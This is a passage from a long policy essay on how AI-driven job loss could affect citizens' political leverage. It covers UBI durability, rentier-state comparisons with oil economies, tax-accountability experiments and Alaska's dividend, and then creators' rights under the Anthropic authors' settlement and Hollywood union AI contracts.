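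In the 1950s, when Social Security benefits were modest and many retirees had none, older Americans took part in politics less than younger people. As the program grew, it gave them income, free time and a shared interest, and parties and lobby groups began to court them. The payments created much of the recipients' political strength, which is close to the opposite of what Davis expects.

UBI recipients would share some of these advantages. They would depend on the money, know that it came from the government and notice a cut immediately. A universal payment also avoids the divisions that means tests create between workers, and the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen considered this one reason universal welfare states survive.

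Workers pay for pensions and expect to draw one, so most adults have a stake in the program. In an economy where AI does most of the work, the tax funding a UBI would fall largely on companies and their owners, who would never need the payments. Many retirees also think they earned their pension, and politicians tend to agree, but a person who has never worked would find it harder to claim they had earned a UBI.

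Retirees bring to politics the habits and contacts of a working life, which a generation without jobs might never acquire. Retirees are also a minority, and their benefits cost the rest of the country a limited amount. A UBI large enough to live on would be a far bigger budget item than Alaska's much-disputed dividend, and so more tempting to cut.

Pensions show that people without jobs can defend a payment while most other adults still work, but they don't show that a whole population without jobs could. Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose recipients were few, scattered and paid only briefly, is a less encouraging precedent.

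### Who would want to keep paying

If recipients cannot force the payments to continue, the payments depend on the people who fund them. In one recent model, those people have a selfish reason to pay. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) describes an economy in which the owners of proprietary technology hold all the political power. AI replaces every skilled worker, the middle class disappears, and companies that sell anything beyond necessities lose their customers. The owners can respond by blocking AI or by taxing their own profits to fund a UBI.

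In the model, people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with the most basic. Suppose every good costs 1, modern technology lets its owner make one for 0.5, and each worker earns 10. Workers can then buy the first ten goods without a UBI. The company that makes the twelfth good wants a UBI of 2, which requires a profit tax of one-third. The maker of the fifteenth good wants a UBI of 5, which requires a tax of two-thirds. The makers of the first ten goods want no UBI.

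The size of the payment therefore depends on which owner is in charge. If a maker of luxuries decides alone, it will choose a UBI just large enough for people to afford its product. If the owners compete by lobbying, the makers of necessities win because they have more customers and can outbid the rest. When lobbying also sets the tax, they get the tax reduced to zero.

The model is deliberately bleak because its workers have no vote. Saint-Paul notes that a worker in charge would choose a positive transfer. The model is useful because it distinguishes between what the winners from AI could pay and what they would choose to pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* addresses what they could pay, and considers taxing both the profits of a monopoly AI producer and the pay of workers who gain. Such taxes might leave every group better off, but only if people keep voting for them.

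A UBI would also not slow the loss of bargaining power. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), companies automate too much because each layoff reduces spending across the economy, but the company that makes the layoff bears only a small part of that loss. If ten companies share the same customers, each bears about a tenth. A UBI adds the same amount to everyone's income whether or not a company automates, so it does not change the company's decision. A country that relied on a UBI alone would automate just as fast, though it would have a higher minimum standard of living. The paper limits this conclusion to the kind of UBI it models and suggests pairing the payment with a tax on automation.

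All these models leave out goodwill, which might be their biggest mistake. Governments support severely disabled people who have no bargaining power, and most voters approve. If AI made a country several times richer, a decent UBI might cost the owners only a small share of their income. But goodwill has limits. In 2025 the US government closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, and ended most of its programs. The programs had taken up about 1% of the federal budget, and the people who relied on them had no vote in the United States. Voters may feel more loyalty to fellow citizens than to foreigners, but a UBI would cost far more.

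### Making the promise harder to break

A constitution could protect the payment from ordinary politics by guaranteeing every adult a fixed share of national income, although Acemoglu and Robinson observe that constitutions seldom restrict taxes and subsidies. A court could strike down a law that cut the payment, but it would find it much harder to make a legislature raise the taxes to fund it. The guarantee would also depend on officials obeying the court, and they might become less likely to do so if the state no longer needed its citizens.

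Ordinary laws also differ in how easily they lapse. Congressional appropriations expire after two years, while tariffs and regulations stay in force until Congress repeals them. A UBI that continued by default would be safer than one that Congress had to renew, because a divided legislature can do nothing more easily than it can pass a law. However, a payment that is not indexed to inflation shrinks in real terms if Congress does nothing. At 3% inflation, it would lose half its real value in about 23 years.

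Even Social Security, which continues by default and adjusts to prices, has weak legal protection. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that workers have no property right to future benefits. Congress can therefore reduce them, and the main protection against cuts is retirees' political influence.

Another approach is to give an organization that will defend the payments a role in running them. In Belgium and most of Scandinavia, unions have helped run unemployment insurance. This gives workers a reason to join and keeps them in contact with the union as members if they lose their jobs, which answers Davis's point about scattering. Acemoglu and Robinson cite research that links this arrangement to stronger unions. But if AI left most of a union's members unemployed, the union could no longer strike to defend the payments.

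If bargaining power is about to fall, people should try to secure guarantees before it does. Bores makes a similar case for public stakes in AI companies. But if a guarantee depends on a later government to carry it out, that government could still break it. The safest gains are those that people receive at the start, such as a lump sum or shares in their own names, and powers that they can use later without anyone's permission. Acting early is also risky, because nobody yet knows how much displacement AI will cause, and a country could commit itself to a payment that it does not need or cannot afford.

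Bores's own AI Dividend has this problem because its payments would start only after an economic trigger, when many of the workers who might have defended them would already have lost their leverage. Until then nobody would receive a check, so nobody would have much reason to write to Congress if a later majority repealed the program. The Sanders dividend would give people something to defend from its first year, but few of them would depend on a payment of about $1,000, and poorer retirees wrote their letters partly because they depended on their benefits.

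## What happens to citizens when the state pays them and no longer needs their taxes

Paying citizens would change their relationship with the state even if no government ever cut the payments. Governments now get most of their revenue from taxes on what people earn and spend. If AI did most of the work, a government could instead tax AI companies' profits and use the money to pay households. Most families would then receive money from the state rather than supply it.

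### From taxpayers to recipients

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this arrangement only moves the problem from the economy to the state. People would rely on the government to correct an economy that no longer pays them, which works only while the government still answers to them. Once the government's revenue comes from AI companies, taxation no longer ties it to its citizens, just as they come to depend on it for more. Citizens would lose their economic influence over the government, and "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans".

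A million families that each earn $60,000 a year and pay $12,000 of it in tax would cost the government $12 billion a year if they all refused to pay. If AI replaced their work and the government paid each family $30,000 a year, they would have no income tax left to withhold, and the government would save $30 billion a year by stopping the payments.

How much leverage these payments give officials depends on the rules. A payment that goes to everyone at the same rate is hard to use against particular people, but an agency that can suspend one person's payment during an investigation can punish a protest organizer without affecting anyone else. Means tests and conditions on conduct save money, but they would also shift more power to officials.

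Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty in culture. If people ask the state to protect them from harmful AI-made culture, officials gain power over what citizens read and watch.

### The parallel with oil

Some governments already live on income that most of their citizens do not produce. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares these governments with ones that would live on income from AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine think governments invest in people partly because productive workers bring in tax. A government that sells oil gains little from a school unless the pupils end up working in the oil industry.

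In their essays, Drago and Laine suggest watching where a state's revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply similar shares elsewhere, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that governments were losing their reason to invest in people.

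Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken a state's incentive to invest in its citizens more than oil does. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and the people to staff them. Oil states also need some people to pump the oil, guard the wells and run the ministries, and AI could replace those people too. Drago and Laine doubt that a universal basic income would follow, partly because a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to fund one might fall behind rivals that did not.

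People in countries with similar oil incomes can live very differently. The essays quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers share the money when they fear their subjects might otherwise overthrow them.

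Oman's case looks much like relative disempowerment, since its people gained good public services while the sultan kept the power to decide how to spend the rest of the money. They got those services partly because of the threat of an uprising, which AI might remove. Drago and Laine expect governments with advanced AI to spot nearly every serious challenge early, and cheap armed drones could make uprisings hopeless.

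Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per resident, and it is still a thriving democracy. But it was a stable democracy with honest officials and an active press long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not. That is encouraging for the rich democracies where many AI companies are based. However, although Norwegians have managed a large windfall well, their government has never stopped needing their taxes. If oil supplies 30% of its revenue, most of the other 70% is tax on people's work and spending.

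### What oil income does to governments

Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani set out the theory of the rentier state in a 1987 book, and later writers have described several ways oil income might weaken citizens. A government that needs little tax has less reason to offer concessions in return for it. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to ask where the government's money goes, and they may not know how much there is.

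A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can also spend its revenue on buying their support or repressing them. According to Brookings, a think tank, Kuwait spent 36% of its GDP on public wages and subsidies, and 95% of the male labor force worked in the public sector. In *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth*, a Cato Institute working paper, Kaznacheev (2026) writes that oil revenue in Iran largely funds the state's repressive apparatus.

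Governments that receive a windfall do not always cut taxes. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compared neighboring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform that gave some of them income from natural resources. The districts that received this income spent more but did not cut local taxes.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found in a 2001 article that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even at similar levels of income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states may differ from others in ways these comparisons miss, such as a long history of weak institutions. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian as their reliance on oil and minerals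 grew. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured profits that foreign companies had previously kept.

If Ross and Andersen are right, the danger comes from income that the state controls, and taxing AI profits heavily enough to fund a UBI would give a government that kind of income. If Haber and Menaldo are right, a country's existing institutions matter more than where its revenue comes from, and an established democracy is at less risk.

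### Whether paying tax makes people more demanding

Researchers can also test the theory directly on individuals. *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) reports a 2010 experiment with 1,863 adults in 93 villages of Blora, an Indonesian district that got most of its revenue from central government transfers and expected more money from oil and gas.

Everyone earned about half a day's farm wage for taking part. A canvasser then laid out 10,000 rupiah, a little over a dollar, to represent the district's income per person. People in the tax group had earned 14,000 rupiah and paid 4,000 of it as a simulated tax, and the canvasser added 6,000 to represent the district's income from other sources. People in the windfall group had earned 10,000 and kept it all, and the canvasser told them that most of the district's money came from transfers and natural resources.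 Both groups went home with 10,000 rupiah.

Willingness to monitor the budget was 5 percentage points higher in the tax group. Participants could also return a postcard saying whether they were satisfied with the district government, and they knew that candidates in the coming election would hear the results. The tax group was 6 points more likely to use the card to ask for better government. But it was no more likely to return the card at all, which meant walking about ten minutes to a mailbox. Paler attributes the effects to participants feeling more strongly that the budget belonged to them. According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, a 2022 reanalysis of her data reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked.

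Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where most people had never paid a formal tax. In 2016 the provincial government sent collectors door to door in a random selection of the city's 356 neighborhoods. The share of owners who paid property tax rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighborhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, a rise of 31%. Participating cost the average participant about a day's household income.

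Within the taxed neighborhoods, participation was associated with being on the collectors' register and not having paid, so paying the tax was not what moved people to take part. Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best, because many speakers at the meetings wanted better services before they would pay. One complained about erosion in the neighborhood and asked, "so why should we pay?" ICTD, a research center on taxation, points out that the study covers a first-ever tax and cannot show whether people stay as active once they are used to paying. Three-quarters of those at the town halls were men.

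Games in Uganda suggest that people can become as demanding about government money they never paid in as about their own taxes, if they are told that a share of it is theirs. In *Owning It* (2020), de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues had 1,032 people play citizens, each paired with a leader who divided a fund of 10 units between a salary and a transfer to the citizen. A citizen who thought the transfer too small could give up 1 unit to take 4 from the leader. When the fund came from a tax on the citizen's own pay, citizens insisted on about 0.4 units more than when it came from oil, aid or an unspecified grant. Telling them that 5 of the 10 units were their own share of the oil money raised their demands by about the same amount, and the same message about aid also raised them. Telling them that oil belonged to all Ugandans made no difference.

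Other results are mixed. In earlier games in Uganda, Lucy Martin found that taxation made people 12% more willing to punish leaders, and made those with the most experience of paying taxes 30% more willing. If that experience matters, people who had never paid tax might react less strongly to being taxed. In Peru, Alvarado et al. (2024) found it easier to strengthen people's sense of owning tax revenue than mining revenue. In *Taxation without Representation*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran identical experiments on large representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. Roughly half the participants signed petitions and gave money to have spending scrutinized, but they did so no more often for taxes than for oil or aid.

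Together, the experiments weaken one part of rentier-state theory. People can care about a budget they did not pay for, especially if somebody tells them which part of it is theirs. A UBI might encourage this by giving each person a visible share. But the people of Kananga could also refuse to pay taxes that the government wanted. Telling people that they own part of the budget does not give them that power, and a government funded by AI companies would not need their taxes.

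### Alaska's dividend

Among democracies, Alaska comes closest to having a permanent universal dividend. As Kaznacheev describes it, a 1976 amendment to the state constitution created the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least 25% of the state's royalties and similar payments from oil and other minerals. The state can spend the fund's earnings but never its principal. The fund invests worldwide and has grown from $734,000 in 1977 to more than $80 billion. The governor appoints its six trustees, four of whom may hold no other state or federal office. Each October every resident, including children, receives an equal payment.

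For more than 30 years, Alaska paid residents a dividend set by a legal formula based on the Alaska Permanent Fund's average earnings. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each Alaskan got $1,022 instead of more than $2,000. A state senator and two former legislators sued. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the constitution protects the fund's principal, but that the dividend has to compete for money in the annual budget like any other program. A 2018 law set the yearly draw from the fund at about 5% of its average value and let the legislature divide the money between dividends and public services.

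Payments have since ranged from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, which included a one-time energy payment. The 2025 dividend was about $1,000, which Kaznacheev says is the lowest ever after inflation. Paying that sum to all 740,000 or so Alaskans would cost about $0.7 billion out of a draw of roughly $4 billion, leaving more than four-fifths for the rest of the state budget.

Alaska has not paid the full formula amount of its dividend in any year since 2015, even though residents have defended the dividend. Kaznacheev repeats the saying that it is "the third rail of Alaskan politics", meaning that a politician who touches it risks her career. In one survey, 81% of Alaskans said that it improved their quality of life. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay the full formula amount. In 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, partly to make room for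 a larger dividend, then reversed many of the cuts when residents protested and campaigned to recall him.

Alaskans are a counterexample to the idea that people who pay little tax become passive. They have paid no state income tax since 1980 and argue fiercely about the state budget. But their ability to vote, protest and sue did not stop the state's popular, universal payment from losing half its dollar value in ten years. Some of them may have preferred the schools and roads that the money paid for, which would make the cut partly their own choice. Alaskans also still had jobs and paid federal and local taxes, as people might not in a country where AI did most of the work.

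Kaznacheev thinks that Alaska's dividend makes residents behave like shareholders and watchdogs, and he wants oil states to copy it. He does not want countries to copy it for AI, an idea OpenAI suggested in April 2026 when it proposed public funds that would share the gains. He thinks the dividend is not a basic income, because it comes from royalties and nobody could live on it. Scott Goldsmith, an economist who taught at the University of Alaska, disagreed about the label and called the dividend "essentially universal, individual, non-conditional, uniform, regular, and provided in cash".

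Kaznacheev argues against an AI dividend because, he says, nobody extracts AI from a shared and limited stock, it is not tied to a place, and private investment creates most of its value. He concludes that income from AI is not economic rent. But he defines rent as income beyond what it takes to bring a resource into productive use, and a company with few rivals can earn that on a product it invented. Drago and Laine call the AI labs "the new rentiers" because they expect this to happen. If competition instead pushes the price of AI down to its cost, there will be little rent, and a dividend funded from it would be small. Kaznacheev has a stronger argument when he says that the public has a special claim on oil because the oil companies did not make it.

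### Paying out and taxing back

In a proposal that the economist Shantayanan Devarajan described for Brookings in 2017, he and his colleagues suggest that the governments of oil states share oil revenue equally among citizens, then tax them to pay for public services. At present, oil companies pay governments directly, so citizens may not know how much money there is or think of it as theirs, which makes theft and waste easier. In Chad, 99% of public health spending other than wages never reached its intended use.

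A government with $12,000 of AI income per adult, for example, might need $3,000 of it for services. It could keep the $3,000 and send each adult $9,000. Under Devarajan's scheme, it would send each adult $12,000 and a tax bill for $3,000. Adults would end up with $9,000 either way, but under his scheme they would know how much money there was and what the services had cost them.

The experiments in Indonesia and Uganda give this idea some support, because the researchers taxed money they had just paid participants, who still became more demanding once part of it went to the government or leader. The form of the tax probably matters. In a separate paper, De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that across countries taxation is associated with more accountable government mainly when the taxes are direct. In their Ugandan games, taxes that people could not see created little sense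 of ownership. A government that recovered the $3,000 through a sales tax, or deducted it before paying, would lose much of the benefit. But deducting it would be cheaper to administer, so officials would always have an excuse to do so.

A corrupt government might not agree to any of this. Brookings' *Two reasons why rentier states would adopt universal basic income* replies that closer public scrutiny could cut the cost of public services and leave more for the rulers, although this does not happen in the model that Devarajan and his colleagues published. Much of the theft also takes place in local offices that the central government cannot monitor, and citizens could do this for it.

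The article's other answer is a bargain for a government that needs money for a large project but could secretly hand the contracts to its friends, making failure more likely. The government pays citizens some of the oil revenue, taxes it back, and agrees that if the project fails, they may pay for an audit and recover part of their taxes if the auditors find cheating. Suppose an audit costs each citizen $20 and a finding of fraud entitles her to half her taxes back. If she paid $30 in taxes, she could recover only $15, so nobody would ask for an audit and the government could cheat safely. If she paid $100, she could recover $50, and an audit would be worth buying whenever she thought the chance of fraud was above 40%. High taxes make the threat of an audit believable, and people will pay them because they expect the threat to keep the government honest. The bargain still needs a court or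 some other body that can make the government pay the refund.

### When the money comes from a few companies

Devarajan's scheme would probably make people watch public spending more closely, wherever the money came from, but it would not make the government depend on them. If the residents of Kananga refused to pay, the province went without the money, whereas the treasury could deduct any unpaid tax from a recipient's next AI dividend.

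The government would still depend on the companies. If five of them supplied 60% of its revenue in equal parts, any one could put 12% of that revenue at risk by moving its profits abroad. Kaznacheev notes that governments have unusual power over oil producers because the producers cannot move an oil well to a friendlier country. AI companies, however, can move much of their income. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) also compare AI revenue with oil rents in *Position*, and point out that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by assigning their intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries.

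Their remedy is a tax on tokens, collected where customers use the AI, with cloud providers checking the token counts that AI companies report. This would make the revenue harder to move and easier to measure. But customers might never notice a tax inside the price of a subscription, so it would do little to make them feel that the money was theirs. That feeling would have to come from what they could see, which is the payment and the tax bill that followed.

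Recipients might also focus on the companies' profits rather than their power. Like shareholders whose dividends rise with automation, they would have a reason to oppose any rule that reduced those profits, even one that limited what the companies could do with their power.

The scheme would be stronger if citizens owned shares in the companies and received the dividends directly, without the money passing through the government. Officials would then have to tax those dividends to fund anything, so a widespread refusal to pay taxes would cost the government money, as it did in Kananga. Citizens would still depend on the companies, unless their shares also gave them votes on how the companies were run.

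## Royalties, consent and the cultural influence of creative workers

Authors are among the first people to receive money directly from an AI company because of how it built its product. In late November 2026 Anthropic began paying writers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The novelist Courtney Milan said she had received the first installment, about $2,200 a book, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026).

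Creative workers can lose income, cultural influence and control of their work to AI. When a publisher switches to AI-generated covers, an illustrator loses her commission, and her pictures no longer have their small effect on how readers imagine a witch or a spaceship. She can also lose control of her existing pictures if a company trains a model on them, just as an actor can lose control of his face and voice. A royalty can replace the commission, but she keeps control only if she can refuse to let her work be used.

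### The right to refuse and the right to payment

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished three ways the law can protect an entitlement, such as one neighbor's entitlement to silence or another's to make noise. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, others may take it by paying a price that a court or another public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. An inalienability rule forbids the sale even if both sides want it.

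The same house can fall under all three rules. Its owner can turn down a neighbor's offer, but the government can take the house for a road if it pays compensation, and a sale the owner agrees to while drunk is not valid.

A compulsory license with royalties is a liability rule. In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed one for AI. Under the proposal, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and owners could not withhold their works. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central collecting body, which would distribute it to creators. A government-appointed committee would set the rate.

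Suppose an audiobook narrator would not license her recordings for less than $50,000, because she does not want to help build a system that replaces narrators. If the official rate comes to $200, she gets $200 and the developer gets the recordings. Goodin objects to this kind of forced trade. The committee could also lower the rate later, when narrators had less money to fight the change and fewer colleagues to join them.

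The usual argument for such a license is that bargaining with every owner costs too much. Calabresi and Melamed accept that these costs can block deals that would suit everyone, and the Anthropic case gives a rough measure of some of them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the settlement's administrator expected to spend about $15 million on a list of 482,460 books. That is about $31 a book, or 1% of what each book earned in the settlement. Negotiating a separate price with each owner would add a great deal to that cost, and the owner of a picture on the web is usually harder to trace than the owner of a registered book. Still, for books, the cost of finding owners is not a good reason to take away their right to refuse.

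A better argument for the compulsory license is that it might pay creators more. Suppose a developer needs drawings from 1,000 illustrators, and any of 10,000 would do. Under a property rule, the developer can find the 1,000 who will accept $50 each, for a total of $50,000. The other 9,000 get nothing, and the model still learns to draw. A compulsory license at $200 each would pay all 10,000, for a total of $2 million.

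The example also shows that one person's refusal can do little. A government building a road needs the houses in its path, so a single owner could block it by refusing. A developer can usually train a model without any particular drawing. An illustrator with a property right can keep her own work out of the model, which may matter a great deal to her, but she can't keep the model off the market unless most other illustrators refuse too.

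### What the authors' settlement paid for

In August 2024 the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for using hundreds of thousands of copyrighted books to train its models. A federal judge ruled that the company could train on books it had bought legally, but had to face a separate trial over the pirated copies. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

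The authors therefore got paid because of the piracy. Under this ruling, a company that buys a $20 paperback and trains a model on it does not need the author's permission and owes her nothing beyond her normal share of the sale. Neither a property rule nor a liability rule protects her, because the entitlement belongs to the company. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, and many similar cases are pending.

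By April 2026 copyright owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed books, or 91%. After about $102 million in lawyers' fees and an expected $15 million in administrative costs, about $3,140 would be left from the fund for each claimed book, before interest. The first installment is about 70% of that, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, and this is consistent with Milan's figure of $2,200. Many authors have to share the money. Vigdor reported in *Authors wrangle with publishers over $1.9 billion Anthropic AI settlement* that some accuse their publishers of trying to squeeze them out of part of it.

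Objectors thought $3,000 a book was too little because the law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work. The court answered that the usual award is the $750 minimum, that the authors might have lost at trial, and that a very large verdict could have exceeded constitutional limits. Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) reports that two appeals law firms filed in August 2026 contest only the lawyers' fees.

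Authors who accepted payment from the Anthropic copyright settlement gave up very little control. They released claims over Anthropic's copying up to August 25, 2025, but can still sue over what its models produce and over anything it does later. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) contrasts this with a proposed settlement over Google's book-scanning project, which a court rejected in 2011 partly because authors would have released future claims. Under that proposal, authors would have been paid for uses they could previously have refused.

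Only 350 people or companies validly opted out, covering 1,802 books, less than 0.4% of the list. This may be because the authors, unlike the Sioux in the Black Hills case, could take the money and keep their claims about the future. Suing alone would also be expensive for most of them.

The settlement did not give them any new power either. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files, which the court counted as a benefit to authors. But the company has told the court that neither pirate library was in the training data of any model it has released commercially, so destroying the files does not change the products that compete with authors. The settlement also covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines. Authors who missed the deadlines keep their claims but would have to pursue them separately.

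### Scripts, faces and synthetic actors

Hollywood's writers and actors bargain through unions, so they can refuse as a group. They have used this power to win several kinds of rights, some much stronger than others.

After their 2023 strike, screenwriters gained some control over AI in their own work. The Writers Guild of America's guide *Know Your Rights* explains that a studio can't require a writer to use AI software and has to tell her if any material it gives her came from AI. It also can't hand her an AI-generated screenplay and pay her only for a rewrite. But studios own the scripts they commission, and Fortune (2023) reported that nothing in the deal stopped them from training AI on those scripts.

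The writers' next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, adds a requirement that studios tell the guild when an unaffiliated company pays them for the right to train a public, commercial AI system on writers' work (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any", but it cannot block the license. The clause doesn't apply when a studio trains its own system. The studio is protected by a property rule, since the AI company needs its consent and has to pay its price, but the writer has no right to refuse and no guaranteed payment.

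The guild's main gain in 2026 was money for its health fund, which will get at least $321 million in additional contributions, $280 million of it from the studios. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026) reported that the health plan had lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024, so members had good reason to make it their priority.

A property rule gives actors stronger rights over digital replicas, which are computer-generated versions of a real performer's face or voice. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), a bulletin from the actors' union, a studio owns a replica it makes from an actor's work but cannot use it without her consent and, in most cases, further pay.

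The actors' 2026 contract extends their consent and pay protections for digital replicas, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Studios have been able to use a replica to dub a performance into another language without the actor's consent, but they will need it for films and shows that start shooting from July 2027. If a studio uses a replica that somebody else made, it must now pay at least a human performer's daily rate.

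Two of the new clauses apply even if the individual consents. A studio may not use a child's replica to show the child nude, even with the parents' agreement, so this is an inalienability rule. During a strike, studios also may not use an actor's replica for work that needs her consent and that she could refuse to do in person. Without this clause, a studio could keep filming with the replica of a striking actor who had consented to it years earlier. The clause is one of the few in these contracts that protect the union's collective power as well as a member's own image.

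Synthetic performers are harder to control because no actor's face or voice is recognizable in them, so no actor can withhold consent. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that observers expected the union to ask studios to pay into a fund whatever a human actor would have earned for the role. The studios would not accept this "Tilly Tax", which would have been a simple liability rule with a known price.

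A studio that wants to use a synthetic performer in a human role has to notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic adds "significant additional value" to the production, even compared with a replica of a real actor. The contract does not define that phrase. If the two sides can't agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, who may award more than a human actor would have earned. The union can therefore make synthetics slower and more expensive to use, but it can't veto them. This is closer to a liability rule, except that nobody knows the price in advance.

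Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty will deter studios. It may, but that depends on how often the union wins. Suppose a role pays $20,000, and a studio thinks the union has a 25% chance of winning $60,000 in arbitration. The expected cost is $15,000, less than the Tilly Tax would have been. At a 50% chance, it is $30,000. Crabtree-Ireland also estimates that the process takes about a month, and on a tight shooting schedule the delay could cost more than the damages.

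Actors have much less control when a studio licenses their performances to train AI. Under the film and television contract, the actors' union gets the same notice and meeting as the writers, but actors have no right to refuse. The union's 2025 contracts for commercials, however, prohibit using performances to train generative AI without consent, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025).

The film and television contract lasts until June 2030. Members approved it with 91.4% of the vote, but only 19.3% of those eligible voted. Until it expires, studios can't withdraw its protections and, according to RedShark News (2026), actors can't strike over AI. In 2030 the union will have to win the protections again from companies that may need fewer actors, which is the difficulty Davis described for shrinking industries. The contracts also bind only the companies that sign them, so an AI video company with no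 human performers has no obligations to the union.

### Licenses for music

Record companies have sued AI music companies and then licensed their catalogs to them. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Suno the next month. Both AI companies sell software that produces a finished song from a written description. Warner said its artists and songwriters could choose whether to let Suno's users make music with their names, voices and compositions.

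An artist who can refuse the use of her voice has a property right in it. Record companies, however, usually own the recordings and can license them as studios license scripts. A guitarist who played on a hit for a day's pay is unlikely to have a say in how the voice or the recording is used.

Union contracts give some singers a similar right. According to SAG-AFTRA (2024), the 2024 agreement for sound recordings requires a label to get an artist's clear consent and pay at least a minimum fee before it releases a recording that uses a digital copy of her voice. The agreement also defines "artist" and "singer" as human.

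| Use of a creator's work or likeness | Can the creator refuse? | Is payment guaranteed? | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's past copying of pirated books | Too late, though owners could opt out and sue | Yes, about $3,000 a book | Liability |
| Training on books bought legally, under the same judge's ruling | No | No, beyond the sale of a copy | None |
| Training on film scripts that a studio licenses out | No, but the guild can ask for a meeting | No | None for the writer |
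| Digital replica of a film actor | Yes | In most cases | Property |
| Synthetic performer in a film | No, but the union can bargain and seek damages | Only if the union negotiates it or wins it | Close to liability |
| Training on performances in commercials | Yes | Depends on the deal | Property |
| India's proposed license | No | Yes, at an official rate | Liability |

Except in the commercials contracts, creators can mostly refuse when the result would be recognizably theirs. They have little control when a company combines their work with millions of other works and the result resembles no particular creator, yet that kind of product could take their place with audiences. Consent therefore protects a famous singer's voice from imitation much better than it protects singing as an occupation.

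### Paying artists to make art

Ireland's government pays some artists directly, whether or not anyone has copied their work. In 2022 it selected 2,000 people from about 8,200 eligible applicants to its Basic Income for the Arts and paid each €325 a week for three years. It chose them by lottery, as in the cash trials of the general population. Researchers also surveyed 1,000 applicants who had not been selected.

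In the government's evaluations, recipients reported spending several more hours a week on their art and completing more new work than the comparison group. A government-commissioned cost-benefit analysis by Alma Economics (2025) found that their monthly income from art rose by more than €500, while their income from other work fell by about €280. In an interview quoted by Wilkins in *Experts Growing Worried About World in Which AI Takes Your Job*, one recipient, Elinor O'Donovan, said that "knowing the money is coming for three years is such a huge relief". The government has now made the scheme permanent, though each artist's payment still lasts only three years.

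The scheme gives artists more control over their time, and some can turn down work they dislike. It also gives the state little power over culture, because in a lottery no official decides whose art deserves money.

More art may not mean more cultural influence. If the 2,000 recipients each produced 20% more, the output of all 8,200 applicants would rise by about 5%. But the Irish public might not spend any more time in galleries and theaters, in which case recipients would gain their audiences partly at the expense of artists who lost the lottery. A researcher could test this by counting what audiences saw and bought, which is harder than asking artists how many pieces they finished.

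### Supply and attention

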